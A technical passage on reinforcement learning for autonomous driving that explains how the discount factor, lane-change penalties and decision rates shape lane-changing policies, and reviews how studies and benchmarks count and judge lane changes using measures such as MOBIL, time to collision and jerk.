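Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* why a planner can get better results with a lower γ than its true goal calls for. Their planner estimates how the world behaves from n samples of each action in each state, then finds the best policy for that estimate. With a high γ, it relies on long chains of predictions, each of which may be slightly wrong. Lowering γ makes it neglect some real consequences, but it also relies less on the least reliable predictions.

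They derived an upper limit on the return that the planner loses. Let H be its horizon in steps, 1/(1 − γ), and let H* be the horizon of the true goal. If the largest reward per step is 1, their limit can be written as

loss ≤ H* − H + 2cH²

The term H* − H is the cost of looking less far ahead than the goal requires. The term 2cH² is the cost of errors in the model, where c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the planner gets more data. If c did not depend on γ, the limit would be lowest at

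H = 1 / (4c)

With c = 0.01, the best horizon by this formula is 25 steps, even if the goal extends over 100 steps. Quadrupling the data halves c and doubles the best horizon to 50 steps. In the full result, c also grows with γ, because a longer horizon allows more policies to be optimal in some possible world, which gives the planner more ways to fit errors in its data. In small, randomly generated problems, Jiang and colleagues found that an intermediate γ often worked best and that the best γ rose with the amount of data.

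The exact formula doesn't help in choosing γ for a car. In the example, the limit at 25 steps is a loss of 87.5 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be a useful prediction. DriveMLP and CaRL also learn without an explicit model, although Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ can have a similar regularising effect in other algorithms. The theory does fit the result from OpenAI's video-game system, where long horizons helped and the system had an enormous amount of experience.

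The theory concerns the loss of return, and a policy can reduce that loss while becoming more dangerous. If late crashes are rare, a shorter horizon may improve thousands of ordinary decisions but worsen the few that matter most for safety. An average score such as nuPlan's would then rise.

### Looking less far ahead when predictions are uncertain

Instead of using one horizon everywhere, a system can look further ahead when its predictions are reliable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a system of this kind. Its γ stays at 0.99. What changes is how many steps a learned model predicts when it estimates the risk of an action:

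prediction steps = normal number − sensitivity × uncertainty

The system rounds the result down and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. It measures uncertainty partly by how much the predictions of several copies of the model differ. At the end of the prediction, it calculates a risk value from the predicted chance of a safety violation (90% of the weight) and the uncertainty (10%). Training then maximises the discounted reward while keeping this risk below a limit. The model is also designed to predict how vehicles will respond to each other, which the paper calls game reasoning.

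Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system and retrained it on a long simulated route with intersections, a roundabout and a motorway. The table shows collision rates over the last 200 of 2,000 training episodes, assuming the increases quoted in the paper are percentage points.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 6.0% |
| Without its adjustable safety margin around other vehicles | 9.5% |
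| Without game reasoning | 11.0% |
| Without game reasoning or the adaptive horizon | 13.5% |

In the last row, removing both game reasoning and the adaptive horizon raises the collision rate by 7.5 points. Removing game reasoning alone raises it by 5 points, so removing the adaptive horizon as well adds 2.5. The horizon's effect may be different when game reasoning is present. The paper plots a version that lacks only the adaptive horizon but doesn't give its collision rate.

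Even the 2.5 points are uncertain, because the full system's collision rate on this route had a standard deviation of 6 points, and these collisions happened during training, not in a separate test. The adaptive horizon can also be longer or shorter than the fixed one it replaces. The result is weak evidence that adjusting the horizon to the quality of the predictions can reduce collisions, but it does not show that a longer horizon would.

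In separate tests on the same route, the full system collided in 5% of drives. The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, which also predicts a few steps ahead with a learned model, collided in 19%. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the horizon.

### Removing the discount

Researchers can also avoid choosing a horizon by using the average-reward approach, which maximizes the average reward per step over an unlimited time. The algorithm subtracts its current estimate of that average from each reward, so an action's value measures how much better or worse than average the following steps will be.

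This approach needs driving to continue after a crash. If a crash ended all future reward, every policy with some constant risk of crashing would average zero over unlimited time, whether it crashed once a day or once a century. Suppose instead that a car earns r per second, crashes λ times per second of driving, pays a penalty C for each crash and then stands still for D seconds. Its average reward is

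(r − λC) / (1 + λD)

Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 1 per second and crashes every 10,000 seconds, while a careful one earns 0.95 per second and crashes every 100,000 seconds. If each crash carries a penalty of 100 and takes no time, the fast policy averages 0.990 per second and the careful one 0.949. The careful policy has the higher average only if the penalty exceeds about 556. Removing the discount gives early and late crashes equal weight, but the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

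Another approach is to keep γ but set it high enough that raising it further would not change the best policy. A policy that stays optimal for every γ from some value up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. Every problem with a finite number of states and actions has at least one such policy. In the earlier fork example, where one branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the other gives 0, 50 and −50 in turn, the threshold for γ is about 0.72.

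In driving, the threshold can be impractically high. In the overtaking example, with a penalty of 100, a drive that has no fixed end and a crash risk of 1 in 100,000, overtaking remains the better choice until γ reaches about 0.99999 per second, a horizon of nearly 28 hours. Above that, the best policy is not to overtake, and as γ approaches 1, it would avoid any extra risk, however small, because a crash would end an unlimited future of driving. Using the undiscounted return of a finite trip avoids this extreme because a crash can cut off only a limited amount of driving.

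## Why do some policies change lanes too often, and others too rarely?

A discretionary lane change is one a driver makes to gain speed or comfort when the route does not require it. A trained policy may make too many of these changes, weaving between lanes to gain a few metres, or too few, staying behind a lorry for miles with an open lane beside it. A short horizon can cause either fault, depending on when the drawbacks of changing lanes occur.

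### When a lane change pays

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty c each time the car changes lanes. Suppose the new lane then earns g more per step than the old one, and keeps doing so. The change adds this much to the return:

g + γg + γ²g + … − c = g/(1 − γ) − c

The policy therefore changes lanes when g/(1 − γ) is greater than c. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon in steps, the gain per step, g, multiplied by the horizon must exceed the penalty, c.

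Suppose a faster lane adds g = 0.1 to the reward at each one-second step, and changing lanes carries a one-time penalty of 0.5. If the gain lasts indefinitely, its discounted total is g/(1 − γ), which is 0.33 at γ = 0.7 and 10 at γ = 0.99. The policy changes lanes only if this total exceeds the penalty, which requires γ above 0.8. If the gain lasts only n steps, the total is g(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the gain outweighs the penalty if the new lane stays faster for at least six seconds, but at γ = 0.7 no duration is enough.

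The result reverses when the loss comes later. Suppose changing lanes has no penalty, and the car earns 0.1 more per second in the next lane for four seconds. It then catches up with a slow van and earns 0.2 less per second for another four, after which the lanes are equal. The change increases the discounted return only if 0.1 is greater than 0.2γ⁴, so γ must be below about 0.84.

| Cost of changing lanes | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 |
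|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at once, followed by a lasting gain of 0.1 per second | −0.17, stays | +9.5, changes |
| 0.2 per second from second 4 to second 8, after a gain of 0.1 per second | +0.13, changes | −0.36, stays |

A myopic policy changes lanes too rarely when the downside is immediate, such as a lane-change penalty, and too often when the downside comes later, such as a crash or slow traffic further ahead. If the penalty is the only downside of changing lanes in the reward, an engineer who raises γ to stop a car from weaving may therefore make it weave more.

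Raising the discount factor γ does not make a policy account for harms that the reward leaves out, such as the time a driver behind loses by having to brake.

The decision rate also affects how often a policy changes lanes. If an engineer raises it from one decision per second to ten without changing γ, the reward per step or the lane-change penalty, then at γ = 0.99 a gain has to last only 0.6 seconds, rather than 6, to offset the penalty.

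### Switching back and forth

Often, as on an empty road, both lanes have nearly the same value, and the choice between them depends on small errors in the network's estimates. Suppose these errors are independent from one decision to the next and the policy chooses each lane half the time. Each decision then has a 50% chance of differing from the last one, so at ten decisions per second the policy reverses its choice five times a second on average. Even if it chooses the same lane in 99% of its decisions, it reverses about once every five seconds. At one decision per second, this falls to about once every 50 seconds. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a car's view changes little in a tenth of a second and successive errors are therefore similar.

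Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) describe an extreme case of changing lanes too often in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, to drive a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. With no penalty for lane changes, the policy constantly issued commands to change lanes in opposite directions, and the lorry drove between two lanes.

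The policy made one decision per second, but a lane change took two to three seconds, so it could reverse a change before completing it. Its input contained the lorry's speed, the available lanes and the eight surrounding vehicles, but not the policy's last action or the lorry's position within the lane. The policy therefore could not directly detect that a lane change was under way. The reward depended on distance driven, collisions and near-collisions, so driving between two lanes did not reduce the reward if no other vehicle was close.

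Hoel and colleagues subtracted 1 point from a lorry's reward for each lane-change action. The lorry earned 1 point per second at full speed, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. If a vehicle ahead holds the lorry to 20 metres per second instead of its maximum of 25, the lorry loses 0.2 points per second, so changing to a free lane makes up for the penalty in six seconds. With the penalty, the policy that controlled only lane changes chose to change lanes in about 1% of its decisions, or roughly once every 100 seconds. It had no collisions in 1,000 test episodes of 800 metres.

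A penalty of c on lane changes stops this kind of switching because the policy then changes lanes only if the other lane is better by more than c. The size of the penalty relative to the network's errors depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, an open road has a value of 100, so an error of 0.5% is enough to cancel a penalty of 0.5. At γ = 0.7, the value is 3.3, and the error would have to be 15%. A longer horizon can therefore make a policy change lanes more often.

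*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar switching in vehicles trained to make driving harder for another policy. When the lanes beside them were empty, they switched endlessly between two or three lanes. The remedy was a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane, which breaks the tie by making one lane better than the others. The reward needs careful tuning, because if it is too large, the car will stay behind a slow lorry.

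The problem also occurs in automated parking. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) describes cars that switch rapidly between driving forwards, stopping and reversing. Its reward subtracts a penalty for every change of drive state, including to and from standing still, and an outer optimisation process sets the size of the penalty.

### Staying in a slow lane

A policy may also stay in a slow lane because the first step out of it brings no reward. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second with a lorry ahead and another vehicle alongside. To get out, it has to slow to 20 for six seconds, move in behind the vehicle alongside and then accelerate to 30. If the reward is speed as a fraction of 30, and the speed changes are instant, the car loses 1/6 per second for six seconds and gains 1/6 per second afterwards. Braking pays only if

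γ⁶ > 1 − γ⁶

which means γ has to be above about 0.89. At γ = 0.7, the policy stays where it is for as long as the lorry does.

*Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Mirchevska, Hügle et al., 2020) tests two such situations in simulation. In the first, slow vehicles surround the car, and the gap in the middle lane is no faster than the one the car is in, but moving there lets the car reach a faster gap further right. In the second, the car has to brake for some time to reach a gap in the middle lane.

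The policy chose among the gaps between vehicles that it could reach safely within six seconds. Moving to a gap is an option, a course of action that lasts several steps and has its own rule for when it ends. A conventional trajectory planner carried out each move. In the first situation, the policy learned to move to the middle lane. A greedy controller, which always took the gap with the fastest path leading to it, stayed in its slow gap because both gaps had the same speed and switching carried a small penalty. In the second situation, the policy learned to brake.

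A long horizon does not help if the available actions exclude the manoeuvre the car needs. A third controller, trained with the same reward and also for long-term return, could only keep its lane, change left or change right. It too failed in the first situation. Each lane change had to take three seconds, and at equal speeds the controller could not complete one safely in that time.

The reward can have the same effect. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) measured speed against the highest safe speed in the car's current lane. If the car follows the lorry at 25 metres per second and cannot safely go faster there, it loses nothing. If it moves to a lane where 30 is safe, it loses 5/30, or 0.17 points, in the first step and gradually less until it reaches 30. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, these losses add up to about 2 points. At 30 the car again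 loses nothing, but it did no worse behind the lorry, so the speed term discourages changing to a faster lane at any γ.

Shi and colleagues corrected this with an extra reward for the change itself:

extra reward = (difference in safe speeds / safe speed in the old lane) × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

T is the number of steps the car needs to make up the difference in speed. In the example T is 25, so the extra reward is 0.2 × 22.2, or 4.4 points. That is more than twice the loss, because the formula assumes the car stays 5 metres per second too slow for all 25 steps.

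The extra reward may also encourage weaving. Changing back to the slow lane subtracts only 3.7 points, because the formula now divides by 30 instead of 25. A car that moves to the fast lane and returns at the next step gains about 0.6 points, even after the loss for being slow in the faster lane. Under the formula, repeating this would score better than staying in the fast lane, where the best possible speed reward is zero. The controller's hard limits on gaps would prevent many such changes in traffic. The formula alone also doesn't show what the trained controller did. Dividing by the same speed in both directions would remove this incentive.

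Policies can also avoid lane changes because they have not yet learned to make them safely. Early in training, the lane-change policy of Hoel and colleagues always stayed in its lane, so it completed every test without a collision but often got stuck behind slower vehicles. It learned to overtake only after about 600,000 training steps, so stopping training earlier would have produced a policy that almost never changed lanes.

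### What extra lane changes gain

If frequent lane changes saved a lot of time, some extra risk might be worthwhile. Mankowski, Mushtaq and Guo (2025), in *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes*, estimated the benefit by simulating 50 drivers, who followed fixed rules and did not learn, on a one-kilometre, two-lane ring road. A driver's "frustration" rose when the gap ahead was shorter than the one in the next lane, or when another vehicle passed. Higher frustration made the driver more likely to attempt a lane change. One aggressive driver also kept a shorter gap at any given speed.

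Over 500 seconds, the aggressive driver changed lanes 12 times on average and an ordinary driver 3 times. The aggressive driver was less than 2% faster. At a typical speed of 20 metres per second, that is a lead of at most 200 metres, or 10 seconds, after 10 kilometres. Part of the lead may come from the shorter following gap rather than the lane changes.

This result gives a rough estimate of how large the penalty for a lane change has to be. If a car earns 1 point per second at the ordinary speed, driving 2% faster for 500 seconds earns at most 10 extra points, or 1.1 for each of the nine extra lane changes. A penalty slightly above 1 would outweigh that gain on average, and Hoel and colleagues used a penalty of 1 with a similar reward scale. The estimate applies to evenly spread traffic. Mankowski and colleagues suspect that an aggressive driver gains more on long-distance roads, where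 vehicles often travel in separate packs.

*Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu, 2021), a student replication project, also found no speed advantage from frequent lane changes. The students trained a DQN on a simulated three-lane motorway, in episodes of about six minutes, and compared it with a version in which a lower-level controller rejected any lane change whose predicted path came too close to another vehicle.

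| Policy | Lane changes per episode | Average speed | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 36.2 | 46 mph | 20% |
| DQN with rules | 8.8 | 47 mph | 80% |

The rules reduced lane changes by three quarters, and the car drove slightly faster. But they did so by blocking changes, so the results do not show whether the network selected fewer. A car with such rules can change lanes rarely even while its policy keeps selecting unsafe manoeuvres.

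Ghimire and colleagues also report that the car averaged 64.1 lane changes per episode in training and 10 in later tests. They conclude that the policy learned to change lanes only when necessary. But much of the drop must be due to the random actions that the training method uses to explore. At the start of training, every action was random, and two of the three available actions were lane changes. A fairer comparison would test the policy without random actions at several stages of training.

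Fewer lane changes by one group of cars can also lead to more by others. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained automated cars on a simulated three-lane ring road. Each automated car was rewarded for its own speed and penalized for each lane change. The other cars represented human drivers and followed the simulator's standard lane-change rules, as all cars did in the baseline.

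The trained automated cars changed lanes less often than in the baseline, while the other cars did so more often. The automated cars gradually gathered in the middle and left lanes, and many of the others moved to the right. Maximum traffic flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane, depending on the share of automated cars. In some scenarios, however, the automated cars drove up to 4% slower than in the baseline.

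Chen and colleagues attribute the lower number of lane changes to the penalty. They did not train a version without it, so the difference could also come from replacing the standard rules with a learned policy. The other cars changed lanes more often, so a designer who counts only the automated car's lane changes may miss some of its effect on traffic.

### Penalties and moving away from danger

A fixed penalty is easy to add, but its best size is hard to predict. *Enhancing Intelligent Vehicle Lane-Change Strategies Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2024) tested penalties of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 for unnecessary lane changes, defined as those made when the road ahead was clear for more than 85 metres. The tests used eight trained vehicles on a three-lane road. The speed limits were 40, 60 and 80, which the paper gives in metres per second (80 would be 288 km/h).

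The highest penalty produced the highest average speed at limits of 40 and 80, but the lowest at 60. The paper concludes that heavier penalties raise speed across the limits, but this doesn't hold at 60. Li suggests that at this limit the vehicles became too cautious and crowded into some lanes while other lanes stayed fairly free. Random differences between training runs could also explain the pattern.

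The vehicles kept safe following distances most often with a penalty of 0.35 at the two lower speed limits and 0.5 at the highest. In the runs that Li examined further, the vehicles changed lanes more often as the speed limit rose, even though the run at the highest limit had the largest penalty. At higher speeds, the rewards for speed and for effective lane changes seem to have outweighed the penalty.

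Knox and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from danger, such as an erratic driver. In the earlier overtaking example, a crash five seconds away, including the lost future reward, counted for 190 points at γ = 0.99 and 17.4 at γ = 0.7. If changing lanes would prevent such a crash, a policy with a penalty of 0.5 stays beside the erratic driver when the crash risk is below 0.26% at γ = 0.99, or below 2.9% at γ = 0.7. The penalty is thus most dangerous in a myopic policy, which counts the penalty in full but heavily discounts the crash.

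Some designers penalise only lane changes that seem pointless, as Li did. Ghimire and colleagues subtracted 3 points when the car changed lanes with no vehicle in front of it. This spares ordinary overtaking, but a car that moves over because another is following too closely or drifting into its lane would still be penalised if the road ahead were clear. A policy might also avoid the penalty by first driving up close behind another vehicle.

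*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) rewards sideways movement towards an "ideal lane" and penalises movement away from it. The car is therefore not penalised for escaping danger if the ideal lane is the safer one. But if the system's choice of ideal lane flips between two similar lanes, the reward will encourage the car to keep changing lanes.

A penalty also does not measure how much a lane change slows other drivers. MOBIL, the rule-based model that Hoel and colleagues used for comparison, can measure this directly. It predicts how each possible change would affect the acceleration of the car and of the vehicles behind it in both lanes. It rejects a change that would make the new follower brake harder than 4 m/s², and otherwise requires the total gain in acceleration to exceed 0.1 m/s². A "politeness factor" sets how much the other drivers' losses count.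 Hoel and colleagues set it to zero because their own policy did not account for those losses either. A similar term in a reward would discourage cutting in front of the van but add almost no penalty for moving into an empty lane.

### Minimum waits and whole manoeuvres

Another remedy is to require a minimum time between lane changes. This prevents rapid switching regardless of the lanes' values, and it needs no adjustment when γ or the reward changes. But it does much less to prevent needless changes, because a five-second wait still allows up to 100 lane changes in 500 seconds, far more than the 12 the aggressive driver made.

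The wait can also keep a car in a dangerous lane. If the car pulls out to pass the lorry and then detects the van approaching fast, returning at once may be the safest action. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and the policy's input needs to include how much of the wait remains. Otherwise, the policy can receive the same input in two situations even though it can change lanes in only one of them. A myopic policy will also give too little weight to the chance that it will need to change lanes again before the wait is over.

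Committing to a whole manoeuvre addresses the cause of rapid switching more directly. Once the policy of Mirchevska and colleagues has chosen a gap, it does not have to choose again each second on the way there. If the gap closes, the policy can break off and choose another. The input also marks which gap the policy chose last, and switching to a different one incurs a small penalty of 0.01 points. The input therefore contains enough information to determine when the penalty applies, unlike the input to the lorry policy of Hoel and colleagues.

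Making fewer decisions also eases credit assignment, but it can lengthen the horizon if the engineer doesn't adjust the discount factor. If each manoeuvre lasts four seconds and the algorithm multiplies by γ once per manoeuvre, a horizon of 100 decisions lasts 400 seconds, instead of 100 seconds with one decision per second. The update that Mirchevska and colleagues published applies γ = 0.99 once per choice, however long the choice lasts. Their two trained policies may therefore have had different horizons in seconds, though both horizons were probably much longer than any single manoeuvre.

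The evidence for this approach comes mainly from the two difficult situations. In 80 randomly generated traffic scenarios, the policy that chose gaps and the one limited to three-second lane changes drove at similar average speeds. Mirchevska and colleagues measured speed and time taken, but did not report how often either policy changed lanes. Their results therefore show that flexible manoeuvres can free a car from a slow gap, but not whether commitment also reduces needless lane changes.

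## How is frequent lane changing measured and judged?

The simplest measure of frequent lane changing is the number of changes per kilometre or per hour, but this does not show whether a change was necessary, useful or dangerous. For example, a car leaving the motorway has to reach the exit lane, and a car coming up behind a broken-down lorry may have to change lanes to avoid hitting it.

### Counting lane changes

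Human drivers provide a rough baseline. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, recorded 16 American commuters over 23,949 miles with no experimenter in the car. The commuters made 8,667 lane changes, or about 22 per 100 km.

In *Modeling Slow Lead Vehicle Lane Changing*, Olsen (2003) found that 37% of lane changes took place behind a slower vehicle. Drivers made such changes less often on an interstate than on another highway. People who normally drove a saloon car made more of them than people who normally drove an SUV, whichever of the two test vehicles they were using, so the habit seems to depend more on the driver than on the car.

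The road can make a much larger difference. A report for NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, covers road segments with between 251 and 3,798 lane changes per hour. Longer segments had more changes, and congested ones had fewer. Where vehicles needed fewer than 450 changes per hour to follow their routes, the total was about 22% of that on the other segments.

The hourly number of lane changes on a stretch of road also rises when more vehicles use it. Knoop's *Quantifying the Number of Lane Changes in Traffic* therefore compares periods with similar traffic density and converts the counts into lane changes per vehicle-kilometre. If 3,000 vehicles an hour make 900 lane changes on one kilometre of road, the rate is 900/3,000, or 0.3 per vehicle-kilometre.

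Knoop's method assumes that lane changes are independent, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the mean. A policy that averages 30 changes per 100 km would then make about 19 to 41 changes in 95% of 100 km tests. One such test can distinguish an average of 30 changes from an average of 120, but not from 35. If a policy weaves, its changes come in bursts and the results vary more.

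### Required, discretionary and reversed changes

The discretionary share is the number of discretionary lane changes divided by the total. An evaluator who knows the route can call a change required if the car could not follow the route without it. But if the car leaves its exit lane to pass a lorry and then has to move back, the return is required only because of the first change. Counting it as required would understate the policy's discretionary share.

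Researchers whose only data are vehicles' recorded positions cannot apply this rule, because they do not know where the drivers were going. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, examined 10,127 lane changes at one German motorway site. Researchers often use the highD recordings to study discretionary changes, partly because the 420-metre sections contain no ramps. Wang and Gao compared each vehicle's average speed in the second before the change with its average afterwards.

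| Lane changes | Speed gain over 1 second | Speed gain over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward traffic, all changes | +0.23 m/s | +0.50 m/s |
| Rightward traffic, changes to the driver's left | +0.36 m/s | +0.81 m/s |
| Leftward traffic, all changes | −0.12 m/s | −0.39 m/s |
| Leftward traffic, without changes towards a suspected exit | +0.04 m/s | −0.01 m/s |

Wang and Gao suspect that many of the drivers who moved left were heading for an exit just beyond the recorded section. They could not check this because the dataset does not give the site's location. A policy trained on all these changes as if they were discretionary might learn to change lanes for exits it does not need.

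The speed gains are also measured over only five seconds, whereas passing the lorry takes about 20. A driver who slows down to reach a gap and then speeds up would appear to have lost speed by changing lanes.

The reversal rate, the share of lane changes that the car undoes within a few seconds, measures weaving more directly. A five-second limit excludes ordinary overtaking. If the evaluator counted only completed changes, the rate would miss Hoel and colleagues' lorry, which drove between two lanes. Counting the policy's commands as well solves this. Some reversals are good driving, such as moving back because a van is approaching fast, so an evaluator should inspect reversals before counting them as faults.

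### The safety and comfort of a single change

Other measures describe how the car carries out each lane change. Suppose it pulls out at 25 metres per second, 80 metres ahead of a van travelling at 30 metres per second in the new lane. The gap at the start is 80 metres, and the time to collision (TTC) is 80/5, or 16 seconds. An evaluator should record both, because the TTC can be high even when the gap is short.

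A fixed TTC limit may not suit every speed. The *100-Car* study recorded 241 people around Washington, DC, driving their own cars for about a year each. In these data, *Driver Behavior During Overtaking Maneuvers from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* found that minimum TTC increased with speed when drivers changed lanes behind a slower vehicle. A minimum TTC that is normal in town may therefore be unusually low on a motorway.

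The braking that a change forces on the follower measures the burden on other people. If the van in the example wants to end up 40 metres behind the car, it has 40 metres in which to lose 5 metres per second. The gentlest steady braking that achieves this is

5² / (2 × 40) = 0.31 m/s²

If the van starts 45 metres behind, it has 5 metres in which to slow down and must brake at 2.5 m/s². In replayed traffic the van doesn't react, so the evaluator has to calculate this deceleration instead of measuring it.

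Evaluators can assess comfort using lateral (sideways) jerk. On one common smooth path, the largest jerk is 60d/T³, where d is the sideways distance and T is the duration. Moving 3.5 metres in six seconds gives about 1 m/s³, while three seconds gives nearly 8. Drivers in Olsen's study took 6.3 seconds on average to change lanes when behind a slower vehicle. Jerk cannot replace passengers' ratings, though, because passengers may dislike even a smooth change if it seems pointless or comes close to another car.

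### MOBIL as a yardstick

Evaluators can also compare a policy's lane changes with those that MOBIL would make. The name of this rule-based model stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give its two conditions. The first is a safety condition:

ãₙ ≥ −b_safe

Here ãₙ is the new follower's acceleration after the lane change. The new follower is the vehicle behind the car in the new lane. The limit b_safe is the hardest braking the change may force on that vehicle. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) sets b_safe at about 4 m/s².

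The second condition tests whether the change is worthwhile:

(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ãₒ − aₒ)] > Δa_th

The letters c, n and o stand for the car, its new follower and its old follower. Each bracket is a vehicle's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before. A politeness factor p of 0 counts only the car's own change in acceleration, while p = 1 counts all three vehicles equally. The threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes with very small benefits. For countries where drivers must keep right, a further term makes moving left harder and moving right easier.

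MOBIL needs a second model to predict the accelerations. Treiber and Kesting use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

In these formulas, v is the speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap, s* the desired gap and Δv the closing speed. For a normal driver, *Agents for Traffic Simulation* uses a maximum acceleration (a) of 1.4 m/s², a comfortable braking rate (b) of 2 m/s², a time gap (T) of 1.5 seconds and a minimum distance (s₀) of 2 metres.

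Suppose the car follows the lorry at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind, and its desired speed is 30. The IDM gives it an acceleration of −0.64 m/s² in its present lane and +0.72 m/s² in the free lane beside it, a gain of about 1.4 m/s². The van is 80 metres behind in that lane, travelling at its desired speed of 30. If the car changed lanes, the van's acceleration would go from zero to −1.8 m/s². No vehicle is behind the car in its own lane.

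The change passes the safety condition. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², a selfish car (p = 0) pulls out because 1.4 exceeds 0.1, while a car with p = 1 stays in its lane because 1.4 − 1.8 is negative. The decision switches at a politeness of about 0.7. If the van were less than about 54 metres behind, the change would fail the safety condition at any politeness.

These results depend heavily on the IDM. It predicts braking of 1.8 m/s² for a van that needs only 0.31, because the model's desired gap at that closing speed is 92 metres. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact when another vehicle cuts in and leaves a very small gap. An evaluator who uses MOBIL to judge a policy is therefore also relying on the IDM's assumptions about normal driving.

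MOBIL is also myopic, since it compares accelerations just before and just after the change. Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out the earlier stages, in which a driver plans a lane for the route or adjusts speed to reach a gap. Suppose a van is travelling at 20 metres per second in the free lane, 300 metres ahead. The van reduces the car's gain in acceleration from changing lanes only from about 1.4 to 1.3 m/s², so a selfish car still pulls out. About half a minute later it is stuck behind the van, which is slower than the lorry it was following before. MOBIL may then approve a change back, in which case an evaluator who counted only the changes that MOBIL rejects would count neither.

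*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) addresses part of this problem for vehicles that share information. It adds to MOBIL an incentive for speed gains beyond the car's immediate surroundings, so the car can respond to an incident further down the road. Even without this addition, MOBIL is useful for comparing policies because it applies the same explicit standard to each and counts the braking they impose on other vehicles. But when a policy's lane changes differ from MOBIL's, the reason may be that the policy plans further ahead.

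### What published evaluations count

A policy may make few lane changes because it is unable to change lanes when it should. Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021) compared MOBIL with three trained policies on a simulated three-lane motorway in *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The car's target speed was 60 km/h, and the surrounding traffic travelled at 20 to 40 km/h. The policies chose only whether to keep the lane or change it. The table names each trained policy by its training algorithm.

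| Driver | Drives without a collision | Average speed | Changes per drive | Changes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIL | 96.0% | 42.0 km/h | 1.45 | 3.7 |
| D3QN | 97.6% | 38.1 km/h | 2.07 | 5.3 |
| A2C | 94.4% | 28.5 km/h | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| PPO | 97.2% | 42.2 km/h | 2.15 | 5.5 |

The benchmark treats fewer lane changes as better, yet A2C, which almost never changed lanes, was the slowest and had the most collisions. The percentages are consistent with 250 test drives per driver. If so, A2C crashed 14 times and D3QN 6 times, and chance could explain much of that difference. Separate tests give clearer evidence. In one type of scenario, a stationary vehicle suddenly appeared ahead on a two-lane road, and A2C hit it in all 25 tests, D3QN in 4, and MOBIL and PPO in 2 each.

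The reward may have contributed to A2C's behaviour. It gave up to 0.2 points per decision for speed but subtracted 1 point for a lane change, the same penalty as for a collision. But D3QN and PPO learned to change lanes with the same reward, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

PPO changed lanes about 25 times as often per kilometre as the American commuters, but this is weak evidence about the policy because the other traffic was much slower than the car's target speed. A fairer comparison is with MOBIL in the same traffic. PPO made almost 50% more lane changes than MOBIL and drove only 0.2 km/h faster, though it had slightly fewer collisions. This comparison still favours MOBIL somewhat, because MOBIL received exact positions while the trained policies worked from an overhead image. On the other hand, extra rules limited what the trained policies could do in the tests.

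The benchmark's comfort measure is the largest acceleration in each drive, averaged over all drives. A2C had the highest value, 2.60 against 2.36 for PPO, so this figure must largely reflect something other than lane changes. In the separate scenarios, a change counts as successful if the car ends in a different lane than it started in, so a car that overtakes and returns would fail, while one that changes lanes for no reason could pass. None of these measures includes the length of the gap the car left or how hard the vehicle behind had to brake.

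Das and Won (2023), in *LCS-TF*, listed five kinds of lane change as invalid. Their policy loses 0.5 points, before weighting, for trying to move left from the leftmost lane or right from the rightmost one. It loses the same amount for changing lanes when the vehicle ahead is faster than the car, or when the vehicle ahead in the new lane is slower than the car. Changing lanes with no traffic ahead loses 5 points, the same as a collision.

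An evaluator could use the list to count needless changes, but it has odd effects. If the car approaches the lorry at 30 metres per second and traffic in the next lane is doing 28, moving over early is invalid because the next lane is slower than the car. If the car first brakes to 25 behind the lorry, the same move becomes valid. The rule favours waiting until the lorry has slowed the car. The 5-point penalty also applies to a car that makes room for merging traffic or moves back to the slow lane after overtaking.

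Das and Won evaluated their system by speed, collisions during lane changes and jerk, but did not report how many lane changes the cars made. Collisions fell by 62.5% as the share of trained cars in traffic rose from 10% to 60%. Without the number of lane changes, we cannot tell whether each change became safer or the cars made fewer of them. The jerk measure is based on speeding up and braking, so it does not capture the sideways movement of a lane change either. They observed some cars giving up an immediate gain in speed to let others go faster, which is the opposite of myopic driving, but did not report how often this happened.

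DRIFT, the risk field of Wang and colleagues, comes with a measure called the Lane-Change Risk Differential:

changes from a higher-risk position to a lower-risk one / all lane changes

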